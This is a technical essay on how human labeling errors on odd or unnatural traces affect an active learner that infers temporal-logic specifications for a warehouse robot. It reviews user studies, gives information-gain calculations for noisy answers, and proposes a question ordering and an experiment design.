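In the first experiment, the search for readable inputs started from examples that people had supplied. For each of 14 small Java methods, 100 crowd workers read a description of the method and gave what they thought was the correct output for eight inputs, four from each source, in random order. Afshan treated the first two answers as practice and dropped anyone who got fewer than half of the eight right. This left 84 people and about 250 answers per method for each kind of input. Twenty students also took part, but they were too few to add much.

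The second experiment covered 17 methods that take text as input. This time the readable inputs came from a search that favored strings with pairs of letters common in *Moby-Dick*. The strings were rarely real words. For a method that joins words separated by underscores, one such string was "inererof yo", while the ordinary search produced a jumble of punctuation.

These are some of the results, with times for correct answers only:

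| Experiment | Task | Correct: readable | Correct: odd | Time: readable | Time: odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers | 88% | 70% | 17.7 s | 60.9 s |
| 1 | Check a chemical registry number | 69% | 95% | 52.9 s | 6.2 s |
| 2 | Replace every symbol in a name with an underscore | 97% | 75% | 15.0 s | 35.8 s |
| 2 | Remove certain punctuation and capitals | 90% | 59% | 20.3 s | 45.0 s |
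| 2 | Capitalize the first letter | 74% | 80% | 11.6 s | 12.1 s |
| 2 | Check an email address | 72% | 90% | 8.4 s | 7.5 s |

Readable inputs were significantly faster to check for 9 of the 14 methods in the first experiment and 10 of the 17 in the second. For those methods, odd inputs typically took about one and a half times as long, and at worst more than three times as long. The effect was largest for the method that replaces symbols. In random pairs of one readable and one odd input, both answered correctly, the readable input took longer only about 9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect.

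By Afshan's count, readable inputs significantly improved accuracy for only two methods in the first experiment and three in the second. The first count is probably too low. For the greatest common divisor, the thesis gives a p-value of 0.106 for the difference between 88 and 70 percent accuracy. That p-value is far too large for 250 answers on each side. The published p-values fit a test that compares correct answers with all answers, when it should compare them with wrong answers. This error makes real differences look weaker.

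With the usual comparison, people in the first experiment were significantly more accurate on readable inputs for eight of the 14 methods and significantly less accurate for two. In the second experiment, they were significantly more accurate for three methods and less accurate for two. This recalculation treats all answers as independent, although each person gave six, so the borderline cases are uncertain. Over both experiments, odd inputs slowed people down in 19 of 31 comparisons and made them less accurate in 11, or in five going by the thesis's p-values.

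Dropping people who got most answers wrong may hide some of the harm, because odd inputs could have caused their mistakes.

### More work, or more confusion

The experiments don't isolate the effect of strangeness, since some of these inputs were harder simply because they required more work. A string full of symbols has more symbols to replace, and a large number has less obvious divisors. When the task was to capitalize the first letter, the rest of the string didn't matter, and neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly between natural and unnatural strings.

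Strange traces can also be more work to label. Flickering lights give the manager more to read, and several simultaneous events take longer to follow. But the one-step trace with a pickup and a delivery at the same instant involves hardly any reading, so if it causes trouble, it must be because the manager doesn't know how to interpret it.

People were significantly less accurate on readable inputs than on odd ones in four cases, all of which involved checking whether something was valid. To check the registry number 7732-18-5, a person has to calculate its last digit from the others, whereas a random string of letters and symbols is obviously not a registry number. In the second experiment, the readable email addresses looked like "heres@pe.HALOL", which is close enough to a real address to be ambiguous.

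People could label the odd strings correctly by rejecting anything that looked like nonsense, because those strings really were invalid. That's a poor rule for the delivery robot. A manager who wants A should accept all 23 distinguishing traces of length three, including the 22 strange ones. Rejecting those as nonsense would eliminate the right formula.

### Mistakes on plain traces

People also misjudge ordinary traces. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave several groups a written formula and a short sequence of pictures, for example of colored lights, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula.

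Since one wrong label can eliminate the right formula, it survives q questions with probability (1 − e)^q if each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The last column applies this to six questions, about the average that Roy and Huang's learner needed on free traces after its initial sample:

| Group | Wrong answers about traces | Chance that the right formula survives |
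|---|---|---|
| Students who had studied finite traces, 2023 | 2% | 89% |
| Students in the same course, 2024 | 3% | 84% |
| Researchers, mostly at a symposium on finite-trace logic | 8% | 59% |
| Beginners who had only a textbook to read | 27% | 15% |
| The same beginners' course, after a lecture | 20% | 26% |

The groups aren't directly comparable. The beginners worked with infinite traces, in which the last picture repeats forever, and answered different questions. The researchers had no prior lesson on the finite version, and their 8 percent comes from just six wrong answers out of 72.

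All of these people also had to interpret a formula, which the manager doesn't, so some of their mistakes were surely about notation. But the manager has to apply a wish that nobody has written down, and the learner never checks whether the manager applies it consistently. The manager's error rate could be higher or lower than any in the table. Even the researchers' rate would be enough to make the loop unreliable, with or without odd traces.

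The same surveys do support asking people to judge traces instead of writing formulas. In each group, people made mistakes far more often when writing a formula from an English description (21 to 66 percent of the time) than when judging a trace.

Judging a formula as a whole is harder too. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether specifications guaranteed that a robot team would win a simple game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of the logic here that can also express measurements and time limits. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it could lose. On average, they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right more often on average.

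Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Accuracy averaged 65 percent, and neither version differed significantly from no active learning.

These tasks require a person to think about every trace that a specification allows. The manager judges only one trace at a time, so the low scores are weak evidence of the manager's likely error rate. But they show why a learner shouldn't just print its final formula and ask the manager to approve it.

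### Errors that lean one way

In the capture-the-flag study, people tended to answer "valid", so they did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

They then found signs of the same tendency in judgments of single traces. They reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues put trace questions to 57 students and 29 researchers, and later to 11 more students who reasoned aloud. When a trace satisfied the formula, correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every round. When it didn't, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones in one round, and participants in another showed signs of difficulty.

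People may lean towards accepting traces that look ordinary and rejecting ones that look like nonsense. These experiments give some support for the first tendency, but the second is an extrapolation from people's success with nonsense strings. Either tendency would harm learning more than equally frequent random mistakes, because a person asked the same question again would probably give the same wrong answer.

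Asking people how sure they are may not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Siu and colleagues found that participants familiar with formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Words with two meanings can also cause systematic errors. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two readings of "x until y". In both, x holds until y begins, but the second also requires x to stop then. The logic uses the first reading.

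Suppose the manager says that the robot must drive slowly until it leaves the aisle. This could mean that the robot must speed up once it leaves, or that it may still drive slowly. If it speeds up on leaving, its behaviour fits both readings. The readings differ only on a less typical trace, where the robot keeps driving slowly, and a manager who never sees that trace can't reveal which reading they had in mind. If the learner asks about it, the manager's answer is systematic but isn't a mistake, and the learner can use it to work out which reading the manager meant.

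People may also wonder why they are being shown a particular example. When Dyer and colleagues showed people several examples at once, those who reasoned aloud assumed that each group was meant to highlight one rule. One participant noticed that a forbidden spaceship journey had a single flight and considered a rule about the number of flights. Similarly, a manager could assume that a stray alarm was included for a reason.

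### Forbidden is different from strange

An example can break a rule and still be easy to understand. Dyer and colleagues tested whether such examples help people work out hidden rules. They recruited 848 crowd workers and compared seven ways to present examples. After they removed people who seemed disengaged, each group had about 30 people. The rules concerned a feeding ritual, a family dinner or a spaceship's route.

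One group studied 12 valid examples, one at a time. In another group, every third example broke a rule and carried a label saying that it was invalid. Everyone then judged eight new examples, half of them valid:

| Hidden rules | Correct after only valid examples | Correct after valid and invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding ritual | 69% | 77% |
| Family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| Spaceship route | 72% | 76% |

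Only the difference for the family dinner was statistically significant, but all three differences were in the same direction. Examples of forbidden behaviour did not noticeably hurt people's performance and probably helped.

The researchers had taken care to make the invalid examples sensible. A solver asked only to violate the specification might break several rules at once, or even the basic structure of the example, such as the difference between a blob and its food, so they asked it to break exactly one rule. For the family dinner and the feeding ritual, they also chose invalid examples as close as possible to valid ones. For the spaceship, they picked the examples by hand because examples chosen automatically to differ as much as possible were too cluttered to read.

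This suggests that the double pickup can still be a good question even though the manager might forbid it. It breaks one possible rule, and the rest of the robot's day is normal. A trace that also has flickering lights and impossible movements is closer to the examples the researchers tried to avoid. No group in the study saw such examples, so the results don't show how much harm they would have done.

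The results also give mixed support for showing the double pickup beside an accepted trace. Crowd workers who could switch between an invalid example and a similar valid one did significantly worse than the basic group on their second attempt at the feeding ritual. They scored highest of any group on the spaceship's first test, but the differences between groups there were not statistically significant. A direct comparison may help people when a trace has many details but hinder them when it has few.

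### When people give up

People can also stop answering. For a harder problem, Dyer and colleagues invented a town of roads, bike paths, houses, workplaces and residents, with hidden rules such as "bankers and teachers cannot live together". Of the 74 crowd workers who started, 48 finished, and 29 of those gave responses that passed the quality check. The exploration and first test took them about 21 minutes, compared with 8 minutes in the other studies. They got 45 percent of the answers right on the first test and 55 percent on the second, no better than guessing.

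The town was more cluttered than the earlier examples, but its rules were also more obscure, so clutter may not be the main cause of the dropouts. Still, the dropout rate shows the risk of measuring accuracy only among people who finish. Danas and colleagues had the same problem with students who abandoned minimal examples. If an odd trace makes the least patient third of participants quit, the remaining labels can look accurate even though many users would never complete the loop.

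The manager is less free to leave than a crowd worker, but may start clicking "accept" just to finish. The program would record those clicks as labels, so they could do more damage than empty answers.

### Valid image, wrong label

Researchers who test neural networks ask separately whether a generated input is valid and what its correct label is. The query loop combines these two questions. The researchers use programs to generate new images, for example by altering a handwritten 5, and give them to an image classifier. If the classifier no longer answers "5", it may have made a mistake, but the altered image may also no longer look like a digit, or may now look like a 6.

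*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five test generators on three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. An input is valid if people can recognize it as belonging to the task at all. According to automated checks, 84 percent of the generated inputs were valid, but some of these no longer had the expected label. A newer comparison of image generators, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2025), also assesses validity and label preservation separately.

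The robot's learner could make the same distinction by first asking "Could this happen here?" and only then "Would it be all right?" If the manager says the trace couldn't happen, the learner would record that a rule about the environment is missing and keep both candidates, instead of eliminating A.

An automated check could answer the first question in advance, but it would sometimes be wrong. Riccio and Tonella's automated checks agreed with people 78 percent of the time and had trouble with images that contain many features. A model of ordinary robot behaviour might make similar mistakes, rejecting good questions or accepting strange ones.

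### The missing experiment

None of these studies keeps the specification fixed and varies only how natural the trace looks. Roy and Huang leave studies with human users to future work. The evidence therefore comes from related tasks, in which strange examples were also more ambiguous, took more work or were obviously invalid.

A direct experiment could use the double pickup and change only details that neither A nor B mentions. All participants would first learn that the robot hands over everything on board when it delivers, because otherwise some would reject "pickup; pickup; deliver" thinking that the second parcel is still on the robot. A random half would then learn that the robot may collect several parcels as long as it delivers them all by the end. The other half would learn that it must deliver each parcel before collecting the next. The first group should accept a double pickup,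 and the second should reject it.

Everyone would then judge several versions of the same trace, mixed with other traces so that the double pickup doesn't become too familiar:

| Version | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Pickup; pickup; deliver", with steady lights and ordinary movements |
| Atypical | The same events, while the lights go on and off at every step |
| Infeasible | The same events, while the robot jumps from one end of the building to the other |
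| Hard to read | The same events, spread over thirty steps |
| Unsettled | The same events, plus a delivery at the same instant as the first pickup |

The first four versions have the same correct label under each rule. In the last one, the extra delivery is a don't-care variable for A and B, but a person who follows the second rule may think the robot got rid of the first parcel before picking up the next. The formula rejects this version, though a sensible person could accept it. Its results belong in a separate analysis because they measure a disagreement about meaning.

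A study needs both groups. Suppose that each group mislabels 10 percent of the plain traces. Strange traces make people more inclined to reject, so the first group's error rate rises to 25 percent while the second group's falls to 5. The average error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent, entirely because of wrong rejections. If the study had only the second group, the results would suggest that strange traces make people more accurate.

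Participants should be able to answer "accept", "reject" or "I can't tell", and should see a few of the traces again later in the session. The different kinds of harm would then leave different signs in the data:

| Harm | Sign in the data | Problem for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Slower answers | Longer times with the same labels | The manager answers fewer questions in a sitting |
| Random errors | People change their answer when a trace returns | It can lose the right formula, although asking again would help |
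| Systematic errors | People repeat the same wrong answer, mostly under one of the rules | Asking again gives the same wrong label |
| Refusal | People skip traces, leave, or answer at random to finish | It gets no label or a meaningless one |
| No settled answer | Many people can't tell, or people with the same rule disagree | There is no correct label to collect |

The experiment would need to be larger than Afshan's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10 to 15 percent, it would need roughly 680 independent answers for each version. With 250 for each, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 10 to about 19 percent. Smaller effects matter in the query loop. If odd traces raised the error rate from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of keeping the right formula through six questions would fall from 74 to 53 percent.

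A larger study would cost little compared with building the learner. Afshan paid about $512 for 1,400 crowd-worker sessions of eight questions each, though prices have risen since.

Assigned rules let researchers count mistakes, but they also make the task easier than the manager's, because a participant has just read the rule while the manager may be deciding what it should be. A second study could ask warehouse managers to label the same traces according to what they want. Nobody could mark their answers right or wrong, but the researchers could see whether a flickering light changed an answer about two parcels.

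## When an odd question is still worth asking

A short calculation shows how high the error rate on an odd question can be before a more ordinary question becomes the better choice, even though error rates for odd traces haven't been measured.

### What an unreliable answer is worth

Suppose the learner gives each candidate a weight, its estimate of how likely that candidate is to be right, and the weights add up to 1. Let w be the total weight of the candidates that accept a trace, and let e be the probability that the person mislabels it. If e is the same whether the right label is accept or reject, the person accepts with probability

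P = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e.

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x is H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Before the person answers, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is H(P). If the learner knew the right specification, it would know the right label, and the only uncertainty left would be whether the person makes a mistake, which is H(e). The difference is the information that the answer carries about the specification:

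bits gained = H(P) − H(e).

The rates in this example are invented:

| Question | Weight for accept / reject | Error rate | H(P) | H(e) | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trace | 50 / 50 | 30% | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.12 |
| Natural trace | 90 / 10 | 5% | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.30 |
| Odd trace | 50 / 50 | 5% | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.71 |

So the odd trace is the better question if the manager mislabels it less than about 19 percent of the time.

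Response time also matters. When odd inputs slowed people down in Afshan's experiments, they typically took one and a half times as long. If that holds for traces and the goal is to gain the most bits per minute, the threshold drops to about 13 percent. *Beyond Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach, using models of human response times to choose questions. For judging the sentiment of words, its estimated annotation time is less than half that of label-only active learning.

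When only A and B are left, all 23 traces that separate them split the weight in the same way, so there is no trade-off and the learner should take the one the manager is least likely to mislabel. The trade-off arises when many candidates remain, or when no natural trace separates a pair.

Errors that are mostly in one direction do less damage if the learner knows the direction. Suppose the manager wrongly rejects 30 percent of the odd traces they should accept, but never wrongly accepts one. If half the odd traces should be accepted, the average error rate is 15 percent. Each answer then provides 0.49 bits of information, compared with 0.39 bits if the error rate were 15 percent in both directions, because an acceptance is now conclusive.

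### Reward learners that ask easy questions

A more general form of this calculation comes from reward learning, where a person usually compares two behaviours instead of accepting or rejecting one. Older methods chose the comparison that would rule out the most reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under the older methods, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because the answer cuts the range in half. The paper also proves that two identical behaviours are an optimal question by the older measure.

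Their own measure is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it, so a pair that nobody can tell apart scores zero. They tested it with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. People found the questions chosen with this measure easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred what the robot learned from them. The method can subtract a penalty for each question, such as for the time it takes or how hard it is to interpret, and stops when the penalty outweighs the value of even the best question.

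Later methods learn from experience which questions people can answer. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on the pairs that a person could not decide between, then favors pairs that it predicts the person can decide between. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) arranges behaviors in a space where hard-to-compare ones lie close together, and asks about pairs that lie far apart. With simulated teachers who skipped pairs that were too similar, it had the best average result on all nine tasks at one setting and on eight of nine at another. *SENIOR* (2025) also tries to ask questions people can answer, by preferring pairs with clearly different motion.

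This work supports taking the person's error rate into account, but it doesn't show that natural traces are easier to judge. In all of these methods, a question is easy when the two options differ a lot, and a search for large differences can lead to extreme behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the person's uncertainty depends only on how close the two options' rewards are, so a robot that jumps across the building counts as easy to judge if its reward differs enough from the other option's. A specification learner would need a model that also predicts errors from how odd a trace is.

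### One wrong label

The calculation assumes that the learner weights each answer by its reliability. Roy and Huang's learner gives every answer full weight and deletes each formula that contradicts it. If the manager mislabels an odd trace 30 percent of the time, the learner deletes the right formula 30 percent of the time, while the question provides only 0.12 bits of information. With a 5 percent error rate, the right formula survives six questions 74 percent of the time. If two of the six are odd questions with a 30 percent error rate, it survives 40 percent of the time.

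Nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake. The two formulas the learner compares both agree with every earlier label but disagree about the new trace, so one of them fits whichever label the person gives, and the learner never reaches a contradiction. It also never asks about the same trace again, because all the surviving formulas agree on it.

One remedy is to delete a formula only after two labels contradict it. If this doubles the number of questions to twelve, and each label has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the right formula has an 88 percent chance of surviving.

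The learner can also give each formula a probabilistic weight. After each label, it multiplies the weight of the formulas that agree with the label by 1 − e, where e is the error rate, and the weight of the others by e. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With an error rate of 5 percent, one answer moves the odds between A and B from even to 19 to 1, which is 95 percent certainty. At 30 percent, one answer moves them only to 7 to 3. To reach 95 percent certainty, the learner needs four more answers favoring one formula than the other, which takes about nine questions on average.

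Shah and colleagues use weights of this kind for their table-setting robot. A formula that contradicts a label keeps a small likelihood ε instead of dropping to zero, so later labels can restore it. But they assume that the teacher's assessments are perfect, so ε doesn't represent a measured error rate. If ε is tiny, a single wrong label can make the learner so confident that it stops asking before a correct label can offset the error.

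### Errors that asking again won't fix

Asking the manager about the same trace nine times is enough only if the errors are independent. If each answer had an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of nine answers would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time. But a manager who rejects simultaneous events as nonsense will reject a trace containing them every time. Angluin and colleagues call such errors persistent.

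Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) had the same problem in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, where the teacher was a language model. The model tended to repeat its mistakes, and one wrong answer was enough to keep the learner from building the right automaton. Their fix requires counterexamples that are certain to be correct. When a counterexample conflicts with the stored answers and the learner can't resolve the conflict, the learner fits a new automaton to a sample of all the evidence and relabels the old answers to match. In a warehouse, a complaint about the working robot could serve as such a counterexample, though it would come late.

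An "I can't tell" button prevents some errors. A 30 percent error rate could mean that the manager knows the answer 40 percent of the time and guesses otherwise. If the manager pressed the button instead of guessing, the odd trace would yield a full bit 40 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.40 bits, compared with 0.12 without the button and 0.30 for the natural trace. Even a learner that deletes formulas would keep the right one. But this depends on people knowing when they are guessing, and Siu and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to who was right.

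Theorists have worked out what a learner can still achieve with unreliable answers. Angluin and colleagues prove results for a teacher who answers a limited set of examples wrongly or with "I don't know". They also review a method by Sakakibara (1991) for errors that change from one repetition to the next, and one by Ron and Rubinfeld (1995) for random errors that persist. *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani, Goldman and Slonim, 1995) allows wrong or missing answers near the boundary between positive and negative examples.

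| Result | How answers go wrong | Other assumptions | What the learner achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakakibara | At random, independently at each repetition | The learner may repeat questions | Existing methods still work, with enough repetition |
| Angluin and colleagues | On a limited set of examples, the same way each time | Someone supplies correct counterexamples to wrong hypotheses | It finds finite automata, and some other classes, exactly |
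| Ron and Rubinfeld | At random, the same way each time | All examples are equally likely | It finds an approximately correct automaton |
| Blum and colleagues | Near the boundary | Ordinary examples never come from near the boundary | It learns regions bounded by two planes, and some simple logical formulas |

The automata results are relevant because every temporal formula on finite traces has an equivalent automaton. But each relies on something the robot's learner lacks. Angluin and colleagues' learner needs correct counterexamples, which Roy and Huang avoid requesting because a layperson can't check a whole formula. The running time of Angluin and colleagues' learner also grows with L, a bound on the number of unreliable examples plus their total length. If the manager is unreliable about every trace with a simultaneous pickup and delivery, L is 148 for traces of length three and nearly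 11 million for traces of length ten.

"Approximately correct" means little when every trace counts equally. At length 20, only about 3 in 1,000 traces have no simultaneous events, and the rest cannot happen. An automaton that is wrong on 1 percent of all traces could therefore be wrong on every trace that can happen.

Another model that Angluin and colleagues review, by Frazier and others (1994), suits systematic ignorance better. Its learner has to reproduce the teacher's three-way division into yes, no and "I don't know". A set of formulas can represent this division. The set accepts a trace if all its members accept it, rejects it if they all reject it, and otherwise leaves it open. If the manager can't decide between A and B, the learner could return both formulas. Together they would accept a trace in which the robot delivers each parcel before picking up the next, and leave the double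 pickup open.

### The case for corner cases

Blum and colleagues can tolerate errors near the boundary because they assume that ordinary examples never come from there. That assumption can be dangerous for a specification, because people often write specifications to settle what should happen in unusual situations.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, where a runaway train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. One moral rule says to minimize the number of deaths, and another says never to divert the train towards anyone. The rules agree in the common cases, when one of the tracks is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group, so only the rare case where they disagree can show which rule someone holds. That case is easy to picture, yet many people would struggle to answer it, so a clear trace doesn't guarantee a settled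 opinion.

Engineers who verify hardware look for unusual cases on purpose. They simulate a design on many random inputs and, as Nadel and colleagues explain, steer the inputs towards corner cases that random ones rarely reach. The inputs must still be legal. In the terms used for traces, these inputs are feasible but atypical. Engineers can also use far stranger examples, because no person has to label each one.

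Evidence from robotics also supports showing people unwanted behaviour. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three models that score videos of robots. The models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. The models tended to score failures too highly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to training mostly on successes. Giving one model videos of real failures first raised its accuracy on simple tasks by about 8 percent, while written descriptions hardly helped. Because the failures were real, the result supports asking about rare or forbidden behaviour, but not about impossible behaviour.

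If the learner avoids odd questions, it still has to choose between the formulas without asking. Random rollouts in environments probably won't expose a bad choice, since they miss most wrong hypotheses. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a bad choice would cost. Suppose A and B disagree in a situation that arises twice a year, and the wrong behaviour costs the warehouse $5,000 each time. With even odds, choosing without asking costs $5,000 a year on average. Following one answer with a 30 percent error rate reduces that to $3,000. In this example, which is also invented, an answer worth only 0.12 bits saves $2,000 a year.

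Asking about an infeasible trace is harder to justify, because the formulas' disagreement about it has no effect on what the robot does. The question is still worth asking if the environment may change, for example if the one-parcel robot gets a tray, or if there is reason to suspect that the learner's model of the environment is wrong.

### An order for the questions

These considerations suggest the following order:

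1. Ask natural questions first. Compare the hypothesis with those rivals that a feasible, typical and short trace can separate from it.
2. For each remaining pair, check whether the difference could ever matter. If it can't, skip the question and store both formulas.
3. Remove avoidable oddness. Fill the don't-care variables from a demonstration, so that only the event in question looks unusual.
4. Explain the rest. For the double pickup, the learner could say: "This may be rare. I want to know whether the robot may collect a second parcel before it delivers the first."
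5. Let the person answer "accept", "reject", "this can't happen here" or "I can't tell".
6. If the answer matters, check it with a different trace, such as "pickup; nothing; pickup; deliver", and weight both answers by their estimated error rates.

Postponing the odd questions is safe in principle. Roy and Huang prove that, with correct labels, the order of comparisons affects only the running time and the number of questions, not whether their exhaustive rule finds the right formula. Asking natural questions first may also eliminate rival formulas that would otherwise have needed an odd question, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

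There is some direct evidence for explaining questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by comparing pairs of movements. In some rounds, the robot first told them which aspect it was unsure about, such as its distance from the person. With this explanation, the robot learned the intended reward significantly better, and participants found the questions easier and their purpose clearer. But they did not significantly prefer having the explanation, and some disliked having to focus on one aspect.

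The explanations in that study named an aspect of the task rather than something strange about the movement, so their effect on odd traces is unknown. They also narrow what people notice. In the study's simulations, answers about a single aspect helped at first but later held learning back because they didn't show how to balance that aspect against the others. Similarly, a manager whom the robot asks about the second parcel may ignore an alarm in the background, which is another reason to fill in the background before explaining the question. The wording could also influence the answer, since "this may be rare" might sound like a request for permission.

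The weakest step is weighting the answers, because the error rates are unknown. A learner could estimate them by asking about odd-looking traces on which all its candidate formulas agree. If the right formula is among the candidates, any label that differs from theirs is an error. But 20 such questions would measure a 30 percent error rate only to within about 20 percentage points either way, and that is already far more than the six or so questions Roy and Huang's learner needed on free traces after its initial sample. The tool's designers would therefore have to estimate the rates beforehand, using many people's answers about many kinds of odd traces.
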